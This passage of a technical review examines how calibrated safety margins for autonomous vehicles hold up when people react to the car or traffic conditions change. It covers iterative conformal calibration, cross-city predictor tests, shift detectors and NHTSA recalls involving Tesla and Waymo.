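Binny and Dixit apply the theory to vehicles that avoid one another. Their method deploys a margin, records what happens, recalibrates, and repeats until the margin barely changes. Each update moves the margin only part of the way to the new value, to limit the swings. In the example that cycled between 0 and 1.40 m, moving halfway gives 0.70, 0.63 and 0.64 m, so the margin settles almost at once. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes a similar technique that slows retraining to prevent large jumps. Partial updates would not help if each extra metre of margin raised the required margin by more than a metre.

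Binny and Dixit prove convergence under a condition on two sensitivities:

1. The margin changes by at most A times the change in everyone's trajectories.
2. The trajectories change by at most B times the change in the margin.
3. After one full round, a difference between two margins has therefore been multiplied by at most A × B.
4. If A × B is below 1, the differences shrink every round and the margin converges to a single value. At 0.5, for example, a difference of 40 cm becomes 20, then 10, then 5.

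They argue that A is at most 1 under mild assumptions. But they measure the change in trajectories by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is an average, and the bound would hold if they used the largest distance anyone moves instead. Between light and dense traffic, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 20 cm and the 90 percent margin grows by 46 cm, so A is at least 2.3. Convergence is harder to guarantee for stricter margins. For a 99.9 percent margin, A is at least 6.9, so B would have to be below about 0.14.

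The vehicles started on a circle, each roughly opposite its goal, so their paths crossed. A neural network forecast positions up to one second ahead. In the first experiment, one vehicle used a margin and the other avoided collisions without one. In the second, all three vehicles used margins. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. One-time calibration used 1,000 recorded runs, and the iterative methods spread the same number over four rounds.

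| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Misses (target 15%) | Success | Three vehicles: collisions | Misses (target 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated each round | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

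With two vehicles, one-time calibration produced a margin that was far too wide. In the calibration runs, the first vehicle kept no margin, which presumably forced the other into sudden swerves that were hard to predict. Once the first vehicle kept its distance, the other drove closer to its planned path, and its position almost never fell outside the predicted region.

### Deadlock

The wide margin prevented every collision, but in 19 of the 200 test runs the vehicle did not reach its goal in time. Binny and Dixit attribute the lower success rate to deadlocks, in which each road user waits for the other. While both stand still, the forecasts and the margin stay the same, so replanning produces the same plan.

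A narrow street can produce the same result. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 m wide, meet where parked cars leave a gap of 5.5 m. If each keeps 0.3 m from the parked cars, 1.3 m remains between them. A self-driving car with a minimum distance of 0.5 m and a margin of 1.15 m needs 1.65 m, so it stops. With a margin of 0.8 m or less, it could have passed. If the oncoming driver stops too, neither car can continue until one reverses or pulls over.

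The success rate gives a stall and a crash the same weight, which flatters the iterative methods. Recalibration alone left six stalls and one collision in 200 runs, and recalibration with retraining left three of each. Few people would accept three collisions in 200 encounters in exchange for 16 fewer stalls. (With so few runs, the difference between zero and three collisions may be chance.)

The rounds of recalibration in the two-vehicle test also carried risks of their own:

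| Round | Collisions | Misses (target 15%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no margin | 42.5% | – | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 16.6% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12.3% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |

In round 2, the margin overshot from too wide to too narrow, much as in the invented example. The theorem guarantees coverage only once the margin has converged, so people have no such guarantee during the earlier rounds. A developer could run those rounds entirely in simulation, but the result would then depend on whether the simulated people react as real people do.

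### Three vehicles, and a margin that drifted

With three vehicles, one-time calibration failed in the opposite direction, missing four times as often as the target allowed. This may be because vehicles with margins took long detours around one another, which were rare in the calibration runs. A developer therefore can't assume the first margin will err on the side of caution.

Recalibration reduced misses to 11.0 percent, slightly above the target. It didn't improve the success rate, and the vehicles strayed farther from their planned paths than with one-time calibration. Only recalibration combined with retraining the predictor brought misses below the target and raised the success rate. This makes sense if the main problem was that the predictor had never learned how vehicles with margins drive, because a wider margin compensates for poor forecasts without improving them.

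The recalibrated margin met the stopping rule after four rounds. When Binny and Dixit continued the recalibration, the margin began to oscillate, especially with less smoothing. They conclude that the point where it had settled was unstable, so small deviations from it grow. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that a margin has settled. Round 2 had come closest to a good result, with 9.8 percent misses, but a developer would have known that only after seeing the later rounds.

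### Allowing for the reaction in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues seek coverage in every round instead of only at the end. Their method starts with a margin wide enough to be safe and reduces it in steps. Each new margin includes an allowance for how much people might react to the change. With r as the current margin and r′ as the next one, the argument runs as follows:

1. Drive with margin r and record the errors. Let q be the margin that would have covered them at the target rate.
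2. Changing the margin from r to r′ changes the car's plan by a limited amount, in proportion to |r′ − r|.
3. The changed plan moves each person's path by a limited amount, in proportion to the change in the plan.
4. Combining the two limits, no error grows by more than κ|r′ − r|. The number κ is the loop gain, the greatest growth in any error per metre of change in the margin.
5. The next margin is therefore wide enough if r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

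The unknown r′ appears on both sides, but the smallest solution is simple. If the recorded errors allow a smaller margin, |r′ − r| equals r − r′, and solving for r′ gives:

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

If they require a larger one, the same steps give:

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ)

If the current margin is 2 m, the recorded errors require only 1 m, and the gain is 0.25, then the next margin is (1 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2 m. Reducing the margin by 0.8 m can increase the errors by at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 m, so they will require at most 1.2 m, which the new margin covers.

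Suppose the errors recorded with the 1.2 m margin require a margin of 1.4 m. The next margin is then (1.4 − 0.3)/0.75, or about 1.47 m. If the gain were 0.9, the next margin would be 3.2 m, because each increase in the margin would raise the required margin by almost as much. With a gain of 1 or more, no increase would be enough.

The method also allows for sampling error by calibrating at a stricter level. With 1,000 runs and a 90 percent target, q is roughly the 94th-percentile error. Coverage then holds in the next round with 95 percent confidence, as long as the planner can find a permitted path.

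*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar allowance to set a threshold for approving credit. Its procedure also starts from a safe value, but it only relaxes the threshold and stops when further progress becomes too small.

### A pedestrian who moves away from the car

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s and also moved away from the car, at 0.5 m/s when the car was 1 m away and 0.2 m/s when it was 2 m away. The predictor did not account for this reaction. Each run lasted five seconds, each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was 90 percent.

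With the allowance, the margin shrank from a wide starting value and settled near 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. Recalibrating without the allowance reduced coverage to almost zero in the early rounds. While the margin was wide, the car stayed far away and the pedestrian hardly reacted, so the recorded errors were small. The developer's next margin, based on those errors, brought the car closer and made the pedestrian move away more. Coverage recovered only after the margin stabilized. Two methods that never updated their calibration ended with margins of about 0.54 m and also covered almost no runs.

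Coverage would probably fall less in real traffic. The simulated pedestrian's random movement amounted to only about 11 cm in each direction after five seconds, so every run had nearly the same error. A margin slightly below that error fails almost every time. Real pedestrians vary much more, so the same shortfall would eliminate some coverage instead of nearly all of it.

In the second test, a quadcopter drone flew among five others. The margin fell from 8 m to 3.82 m in one step and to about 1 m after five steps, and coverage stayed above 90 percent. This test provides little evidence on whether the allowance is necessary, because all four methods avoided every collision and recalibration without the allowance also kept its coverage. The other drones had learned to fly among vehicles that avoid collisions, so a change in one drone's margin hardly affected them.

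### When the margin converges

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margin converges if the loop gain κ is below 1/3, but the quadcopter test used a gain of 0.6. They show that the next margin's distance from the stable margin is at most 2κ/(1 − κ) times the current distance when the margin increases, and at most 2κ/(1 + κ) times when it decreases. At a gain of 0.6, an increase can at most triple the distance, while a decrease removes at least a quarter of it.

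The quadcopter result is still consistent with the theory because the margin started at its upper limit. Each new margin is wide enough for the behaviour it produces, so without sampling error it can't fall below the stable value. A margin that starts above that value therefore only decreases, and it converges for any gain below 1. But sampling error can push the margin too low, so that the next step increases it. Only the 1/3 condition rules out growing swings in that case.

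Convergence and coverage are separate guarantees. The coverage guarantee holds for each round at any gain below 1, provided the developer's figure for the gain isn't too low.

### What the guarantee assumes about people

The limit on people's reactions is the hardest assumption to justify. It has to hold for each individual, with the person's intentions unchanged. But someone at the kerb either waits or crosses, and a small change in the car's approach can change that decision. If a 10 cm change in the margin makes a pedestrian cross instead of waiting, and the pedestrian walks 7.5 m in the next five seconds, the gain is at least 7.5/0.1 = 75, and the method fails.

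Total variation distance suits such decisions better because it measures how many people change their decision, not how far they move. Even so, a change in one decision out of 100 can be too much for a 99.9 percent margin.

Calculating the limit from a model of human movement is also impractical. The formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues gives a value that grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. If differences grow by 10 percent every tenth of a second, they are 117 times as large after five seconds. The researchers suggest estimating the gain instead, by driving with several margins and finding the steepest change in people's paths between any two margins. Li and colleagues say the sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest judging its range from knowledge of the problem.

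The method also needs a starting margin that is already safe. In a simulation this margin can be very wide, but a wide margin could make a real car too cautious to enter a busy street. The car would then record few of the encounters for which it needs a smaller margin, and this deadlock could stop the procedure before its first step.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the car repeats comparable episodes. In the car-pedestrian test, the car made one plan in advance and carried it out 1,000 times against the same forecast. Real encounters differ in layout, speed and number of people, and a real car replans as it goes. The theorem also assumes that the mix of people's intentions stays the same from one round to the next. Perdomo and colleagues similarly assume that the same model always produces the same distribution of data. Both assumptions fail if people learn, since a pedestrian who has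 encountered a hundred robotaxis may treat the same software differently from one who has encountered none.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams of cooperating robots, where these assumptions are more plausible. Engineers know how the robots' software responds to a new margin, so they can sometimes calculate the sensitivity. If no permitted margin satisfies the update rule, the team returns to its initial, cautious margin.

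### Recalibrating a real fleet after each release

These methods are research proposals, and published accounts from robotaxi companies don't describe such a procedure. A company that wanted the guarantee for its fleet would have to treat any update that changes how the car moves as a new release, even if the margin stays the same.

The company would need new recordings for every release, labelled by software version. With the sampling allowance that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, a 99.9 percent target requires about 1.5 million episodes. An exact calculation for independent cases lowers the minimum to 2,995, although so few would give a very wide margin. A thousand cars that each have one encounter every ten seconds would record 3.6 million encounters in ten hours, so volume alone is not the obstacle.

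Those encounters are not independent, because many involve the same car, street or crowd. Cherenson and Panagou count a whole mission as one calibration case, however many robots take part. If a company counted each trip as one case, a thousand cars making 20 trips a day each would take 75 days to collect 1.5 million cases. If it released software more often than that, it would change people's behaviour again before it had finished calibrating. The company would also need separate counts for conditions in which people react differently, such as dense traffic.

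Estimating the loop gain would require an experiment. The company could randomly assign slightly different margins to trips and compare how people move on the same streets. Randomization would separate the effect of the margin from that of weather or time of day. But the experiment would expose people to narrower margins without their consent, so the company would have to start with margins it already had good reason to think safe.

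Such an experiment would also miss slow changes. People can't easily learn what to expect from a margin that varies from trip to trip, and habits may take months to form after a release. Other companies' robotaxis may influence those habits too. The company would therefore have to keep checking coverage long after the margin seemed to have settled, and keep the older, wider margin ready in case coverage fell.

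## Tests of prediction models on recorded traffic from other places and conditions

Researchers can train a trajectory predictor on recordings from one city or type of scene, run it on recordings from another, and compare the errors. Recordings contain real behaviour, whereas simulated pedestrians react only as they were programmed or trained to. Most of these tests report average errors instead of coverage, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether a safety margin would hold.

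### How to read the errors

Most predictors output several possible paths for each road user, usually six, and give each a probability. The common measures are:

- Average displacement error: the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the whole forecast.
- Final displacement error: the distance at the last moment of the forecast.
- Minimum average or final error (minADE and minFDE): the error of whichever predicted path came closest.
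- Brier-minFDE: the minimum final error plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to the closest path.
- Miss rate: the share of cases in which no predicted path comes within a set distance of the truth, often 2 m.
- Collision rate: the share of cases in which a predicted path runs into another road user's actual path.

The minimum error is a suitable measure for a planner that keeps clear of all six predicted paths. A planner that relies only on the most likely path faces much larger errors. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) tested a leading predictor called QCNet and found an average minimum final error of 0.70 m after 4.1 s, compared with 2.17 m for the most likely path.

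The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the comparison. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, trained a predictor called MTR on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested it on nuScenes. Its prediction error (brier-minFDE) rose 46 percent, from 2.13 on Waymo's recordings to 3.10 on nuScenes. A copy of MTR trained on nuScenes scored 2.86 there, so the Waymo-trained copy's error was only 8 percent higher than the local copy's. The local copy had far fewer recordings to learn from, so 8 percent may understate the effect of unfamiliar traffic. A developer choosing training data would look at the 8 percent difference, but the 46 percent increase matters for a safety margin calibrated on Waymo data, whatever caused it. Such a margin would be based on the smaller errors.

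### Which changes do the most damage

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) re-sorted about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset so that the test scenes differed from the training scenes in one chosen respect. The recording and labelling methods stayed the same, whereas they usually differ between separate datasets.

They created three distribution shifts. For the busy-scene test, they held out the 15 percent of scenes with the most background road users (those who do not influence the vehicle whose path the model predicts) and deleted these road users from the scenes. For the safety test, they held out the 15 percent of scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores, such as scenes where several vehicles are about to cross the predicted vehicle's path. For the layout test, they held out unfamiliar road layouts, mostly long, straight corridors.

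The table shows the average change for four widely used predictors, compared with scenes like those they trained on.

| Test scenes | Minimum final error | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.4% | +2% | +1% |
| Busiest scenes, background road users deleted | +23% | +30% | −24% |
| Most safety-relevant scenes | +13% | +1% | +30% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | +17% | +9% | −5% |

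Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test. Individual models' miss and collision rates changed by up to 7 percent even under random selection, so differences of a few percent mean little.

The busy-scene test changes two things at once, but a simple reference model helps to separate their effects. This model uses only the predicted vehicle's own past movement, so deleting other road users cannot affect it. Its final error rose by 12 percent, which suggests that roughly half of the 23 percent increase comes from the busy scenes. This is some evidence that forecast errors grow with the number of road users, but it is weak evidence about traffic density because many background road users may be parked cars.

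In the layout test, the four predictors got 8 to 37 percent worse, while the reference model improved by 5 percent. The straight corridors were therefore not harder in themselves, and the predictors had apparently learned to rely on road shapes that were missing from the test.

In the safety test, which matters most for a self-driving car, the collision rate rose by 30 percent while the miss rate barely changed, so a single measure can be misleading. A collision here means that a predicted path came within 0.25 m of another road user's actual path, which indicates an implausible forecast rather than a crash. The collision rate for Wayformer, the most accurate of the four predictors, rose from 5.2 to 6.6 percent.

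An earlier benchmark tested only the effect of changes in road layout. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, sorted the Argoverse recordings into ten groups by road geometry, trained models on seven and tested them on the other three. The minimum final error of the three strongest models rose by 5 to 15 percent. An older model's error rose by only 7 percent, but it reached 4.73 m on the unfamiliar roads, compared with 1.38 m for the strong model with the largest percentage increase. A small increase can therefore just mean that a model was poor to begin with. Navarro and colleagues similarly found that the most accurate models were generally not the most stable.

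Ye and colleagues also reduced the loss by giving each vehicle's position as its distance along the lane and its offset from the lane's centre, which makes a bend look much like a straight road in the model's input. With this change, the loss for one strong model, HiVT, fell from 15 to 2 percent, while its error on familiar roads rose by only 3 cm. The method depends on people following lanes, so it would probably help less with pedestrians or with traffic that ignores lane markings.

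### From one city to another

The straight-line predictor that Long and colleagues used did almost equally badly in Boston and Singapore, but a learned system can lose much more accuracy when moved from one city to the other. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, only on the Boston part of nuScenes and compared its planned paths with those of the human drivers in the recordings.

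| Location | Distance from human driver's path | Planned paths that hit something |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

The distance rose by 74 to 116 percent. The collision rate rose by an even larger percentage, but such low rates are based on few events. The three districts also differ a lot from one another, so a system validated in Queenstown could perform much worse in Holland Village. In a second test, the model adapted to its new surroundings during the test and recovered 10 to 36 percent of the lost path accuracy. SparseDrive works from camera images, so its performance may have dropped because of unfamiliar buildings and road markings as well as the way people drive.

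Feng and colleagues had removed that complication by giving their predictor recorded positions instead of images. They trained AutoBot, a small predictor, on 10,000 samples from one city at a time, all from a single dataset, nuPlan. The figures are brier-minFDE, so lower is better.

| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
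| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Every model performed best in the city where it was trained. Feng and colleagues note that the model trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, had the worst average. Driving on the left can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore. The Boston model performed very poorly in Pittsburgh even though the Pittsburgh model performed quite well in Boston, so a developer can't assume that a move is safe because the reverse move went well.

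Later work suggests that training on several cities helps. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) fine-tuned a planner on three of nuPlan's four cities and tested it on the fourth. The improvement carried over almost fully when the test city was Boston, Pittsburgh or Las Vegas, but only partly when it was Singapore. These results are not directly comparable with Feng and colleagues' table because the study tested planning instead of forecasting and fine-tuned an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

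### More data or better design

Yao and colleagues expected a larger training set to make predictors more robust. They trained three models on Argoverse 2, a US dataset, and tested them on Waymo's recordings, then swapped the two datasets. After they matched the two formats, Waymo's dataset had about 472,000 training samples and Argoverse 2 had about 200,000.

The larger set did not seem to help. Their own model, EP-Q, had almost the same average error on Waymo's recordings as at home when they trained it on Argoverse 2. When they trained it on Waymo's recordings, its error rose by 78 percent on Argoverse 2. (These figures are for the single best guess.)

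Part of this contrast comes from the test data. Comparing models on the same test recordings gives a different result:

| Test recordings | EP-Q trained on the same dataset | EP-Q trained on the other dataset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.82 m | 1.14 m | 39% |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 m | 1.46 m | 26% |

By this comparison, the model trained on Waymo's larger dataset transferred somewhat better. Argoverse 2 was harder to predict. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because they gave the models 5 s of each Waymo scene to observe instead of 1.1 s, to match the formats, so some of the difficult manoeuvres had already happened before the forecast began. They also note that the Argoverse 2 data are noisier.

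Better model design helped a little. EP-Q represents paths as smooth polynomial curves, which prevents it from learning measurement noise, and it has less than a twentieth of QCNet's parameters. When tests moved from Waymo's recordings to Argoverse 2, EP-Q's minimum final error rose by 49 percent and QCNet's by 74 percent. But QCNet started from a lower error, and both ended at about 1.2 m. EP-Q's minimum average error was 12 percent lower than QCNet's after the move, though this comparison slightly favors EP-Q because memory limits forced the researchers to give QCNet only part of each scene.

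Feng and colleagues separated the effect of the amount of data from that of its source more cleanly by training AutoBot on 30,000 Waymo samples and on the full set of 1.8 million. More data helped, but with strongly diminishing returns. Training on 60 times as much data lowered the model's prediction error (brier-minFDE) by 16 percent on nuScenes and 20 percent on Argoverse 2.

Even when each model was trained on the same number of samples (30,000), the one trained on Waymo's recordings did best on unfamiliar data. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the variety of Waymo's scenes, which have about twice the share of left and right turns found in the other two datasets.

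They then trained MTR on all three datasets together. Its brier-minFDE on nuScenes fell from 2.86 to 2.27, with the largest gains in rare manoeuvres. It fell from 8.13 to 2.98 for right-hand U-turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 for straight driving. Adding data from elsewhere is therefore most useful when it covers situations that the original data lacks. The combined training made no difference on Waymo's own recordings, which already made up most of the combined set.

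A small local sample can also improve predictions considerably. *STEP* (2025) found that models trained only on Argoverse 2 did much worse on German roundabouts than locally trained ones. After fine-tuning on a small part of the roundabout data, they did about as well as the locally trained models, and sometimes better, with far less computation. In *DeepUrban* (2026), adding drone recordings from Munich to the nuScenes training data reduced errors by up to 44 percent. A developer who fine-tunes a predictor this way also needs separate local recordings to recalibrate the margin.

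Developers may be able to tell in advance which existing recordings will be most useful. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained a network to summarize scenes from 24 datasets as short lists of numbers. They approximated each dataset's summaries by a bell-shaped distribution and calculated the KL divergence between each pair of datasets. Predictors generally transferred better between datasets with a smaller divergence. This supports ranking possible data sources by a measured distance. The divergence doesn't provide a radius for a robust margin, because it is calculated from the scenes alone and the margin also depends on the errors of a particular predictor.

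### Weather

Tests in real bad weather are scarce because, as Navarro and colleagues note, datasets of road users' paths seldom record the weather or time of day. The main exception is the 2021 Shifts dataset, described in *Forecasting the Past*. The dataset contains about 425,000 ten-second scenes from six places in Russia, Israel and the United States, labelled by season, time of day and precipitation. The test scenes include two cities absent from the training data, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow.

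Because the city and the weather can both differ from the training data, an overall result on Shifts can't show how much either one matters. Even a comparison within one city wouldn't isolate how snow changes driving, because snow can also make the car's measurements of other vehicles' positions noisier, and the predictor relies on those measurements. The vehicles would then seem to move more erratically even if people drove exactly as before. To separate changes in driving from sensor noise, researchers would need an independent record of where everyone was, for example from roadside sensors that worked reliably in snow.

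### Whether a calibrated margin survives

Long and colleagues calibrated a 90 percent margin on nuScenes vehicles driving straight, then tested its coverage on vehicles that were turning. They used 49,787 recorded paths, and the predictor forecast each vehicle's position 6 s ahead from 2 s of observed motion. They repeated the test 1,000 times, drawing 1,000 calibration cases each time.

The table compares the ordinary margin with three robust ones. The last column shows how often a calibration set produced a margin with at least 90 percent coverage.

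| Margin | Allowance for the shift | Average size | Average coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 20.3 m | 66.9% | 0% |
| Added distance | 8 m for every error | 31.1 m | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, guaranteed on average | 5 m for every error, plus 5% of cases unrestricted | 30.2 m | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, guaranteed for most calibration sets | Same | 36.7 m | 96.9% | 100% |

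A calibrated margin can therefore lose much of its protection on real recordings, and widening it can restore the coverage. But a developer with no recordings of turning vehicles would have had little basis for choosing an 8 m allowance over a 2 m one.

The experiment exaggerates the problem. A sensible developer would include turns in the calibration data, so a more realistic shift would be a change in how common they are. If the 20.3 m margin covers 90 percent of straight-driving vehicles, it would cover about 85 percent of all vehicles when one in five turns. A straight-line forecast also necessarily misses turns that a learned predictor might anticipate from the map.

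If the planner had to keep margins of 20 to 37 m for the whole six seconds, the car would be unable to enter most junctions. The margins are much smaller for the near future, when the car has the least time to correct a mistake. In the researchers' example without a shift, the margin grows from about 1 m at half a second ahead to 27 m at six seconds ahead.

The studies of learned predictors in this section do not report coverage, but it can be roughly estimated from the rise in average error. Suppose a predictor's errors follow an exponential distribution and their mean rises by 23 percent, as the minimum final error did in the busy-scene test. A margin set to cover 90 percent of cases would then cover about 85 percent, and one set to cover 99.9 percent would fail 3.6 times as often as intended. Real errors may have a longer tail, and the tail may grow faster than the mean, so the figure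 for the stricter margin is especially uncertain.

### Detecting a shift while driving

A car could keep its normal margin in familiar conditions and widen it when a monitor reports something unusual. *Forecasting the Past* avoids having to wait for forecast errors by testing the model on movement that the car has already seen:

1. The monitor splits each road user's observed path into an earlier and a later half.
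2. A small added network predicts the later half from the earlier one. The original predictor stays unchanged.
3. The monitor compares this prediction with what happened and calculates how strongly the error would push the network's internal values to change (the gradient).
4. A large gradient suggests that the scene differs from the training data.

The calculation took 3 to 4 milliseconds in a simulator, which is fast enough for a moving car. The calculation can only detect a change that already shows in the observed movement, so it would give no advance warning of a pedestrian who stands at the kerb like everyone else and then steps out.

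*Forecasting the Past* measures detection accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect detection gives 100 percent. On the Shifts dataset, its method reached 71.0 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for the best earlier method.

AUROC alone doesn't determine how many alarms are false, but it does if the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, the results convert as follows:

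| Test | AUROC | False alarms on familiar scenes if the monitor catches 90% of shifted ones |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts dataset, best earlier method | 56.8% | 85% |
| Shifts dataset, *Forecasting the Past* | 71.0% | 69% |
| Argoverse, fast vehicles absent from training | 79.2% | 55% |
| Simulated intersection, imminent collisions | 96.1% | 11% |

A developer could instead limit false alarms on the Shifts dataset to 10 percent, but the monitor would then miss 69 percent of shifted scenes. Those error rates are too high for deciding how much room to give an individual pedestrian. If 50 of every 1,000 scenes came from unfamiliar conditions, for example, the monitor would miss about 35 of them, and 95 of its roughly 110 alarms would be false.

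Combining scenes works much better. On the same assumption, averaging the scores of 25 independent scenes from the same conditions would detect 90 percent of shifts, with false alarms less than 1 percent of the time. Collecting 25 scenes at one every ten seconds takes about four minutes, but getting independent ones would take longer in practice because successive scenes in the same street resemble one another. The monitor seems better suited to detecting that a car has entered a different kind of traffic than to warning about a single encounter.

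The high score at the simulated intersection was for an easier task. The monitor had to recognize an episode one second before a collision, when the vehicles may already have been moving abnormally. In a merging scenario, every method in the comparison scored at least 99 percent.

When the researchers removed turns or fast vehicles from the Argoverse training data, the unfamiliar scenes often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of what the method relies on. They suspect that training had not worked properly with so much data missing. A car that raised an alarm only for large gradients would have missed many of these scenes.

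In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) monitor forecast errors with a method based on CUSUM, a standard technique that adds up evidence of unusually large errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. They found that errors in real traffic often fall into a low group and a high group, so a single threshold raises alarms too late or too often. Adjusting the threshold to the current group reduced both delays and false alarms. Like any method that uses actual errors, theirs has to wait for the forecast period to pass before it can measure them.

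### What recorded traffic leaves out

Datasets usually differ in how the traffic was recorded as well as in how road users behave. Recordings from a car have gaps where one vehicle hides another, while drone recordings show nearly everything. In *HetroD* (2026), predictors trained on drone recordings transferred better to other drone recordings than those trained on recordings from cars. Part of the drop in performance in such tests therefore comes from a change of viewpoint, which a robotaxi company using the same sensors everywhere would not face.

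Yao and colleagues note that the creators of both Waymo's dataset and Argoverse 2 searched their recordings for difficult situations, so average errors on these datasets are little guide to how often a fleet would meet such situations. *Beyond Features* (2025) compared Argoverse 2 with a mainly German dataset and found that each model did best on its own data. But the second dataset also included rural roads, speeds of up to 150 km/h and differently divided lanes, so the result can't be attributed to German driving habits.

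The 24 datasets that Westny and colleagues compared also come from only eight countries: the United States, Germany, China, Singapore, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Cyprus and Bulgaria. None is in Africa, South America or South Asia, where driving habits may differ more from those in the usual training data.

Finally, recorded road users cannot react to the car under test. If SparseDrive plans to pull out in front of a Singapore driver, the recorded driver carries on as if the original car had stayed where it was. The test may count a collision that the driver would have avoided by braking. It can also miss a danger, because a pedestrian who waited for a human driver in the recording will also wait for the automated car, however it drives. Recorded data can't reveal an interaction-driven shift. To measure one, a company has to drive its own car in the new city and check the forecasts against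 what people there do.

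## What defect investigations and recalls show about deployed fleets

Defect investigations and recalls concern cars that have driven among people who can react to them, and tests on recorded traffic cannot reproduce those reactions. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) starts an investigation with a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to an engineering analysis. If it then finds a safety defect and the company does not recall the vehicles, a panel considers whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. In a recall query, NHTSA examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. A recall for a software defect usually means an update that does not require taking the car to a workshop.

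Defect investigation and recall records list incidents that someone noticed and reported. They rarely include the number of similar situations the cars handled correctly, which is needed to calculate a failure rate, and they have no data on forecast errors. But they can show what kind of change a system failed to handle.

| NHTSA file | Subject | Vehicles | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE24031, October 2024 | Tesla, poor visibility | 2,410,002 | Sensing |
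| EA26002, March 2026 | Tesla, poor visibility | 3,203,754 | Sensing |
| Recall 25E084, December 2025 | Waymo, stopped school buses | 3,067 | Waymo's own prediction software |
| Recall query RQ26006, November 2026 | Waymo, stopped school buses | 2,895 | Not yet established |
| Recall 26E035, June 2026 | Waymo, freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 | Road layout |
| Recall 26E086, November 2026 | Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Road layout |
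| Second recall of November 2026 | Waymo, police hand signals | Apparently 4,488 | Rules, and a blocked view |

The first three counts come from NHTSA's own files and the other four from press accounts of those files. Each count includes every vehicle with the software in question, not just those that showed the problem.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

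NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation after four crashes in poor visibility and had identified nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) dates the fatal crash to November 2023, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it killed a pedestrian. Press accounts differ on whether one or two other people were hurt. NHTSA's table lists two incidents with injuries but only one injury and one death, so it probably counts the fatal crash as an injury incident.

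In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A safety margin offers no protection against a vehicle that the car hasn't detected, because the planner adds the margin to a predicted position and an undetected vehicle has none. Widening the margin from 1 m to 3 m, or recalibrating it on drivers' behaviour in fog, would make no difference.

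A late alert also leaves the driver too little time to respond. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver takes 1.5 s to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car covers 45 m before braking starts and 56 m afterwards. The alert has to come at least 101 m before the stopped vehicle, or 3.4 s away at 30 m/s, and earlier still if the driver has stopped paying attention.

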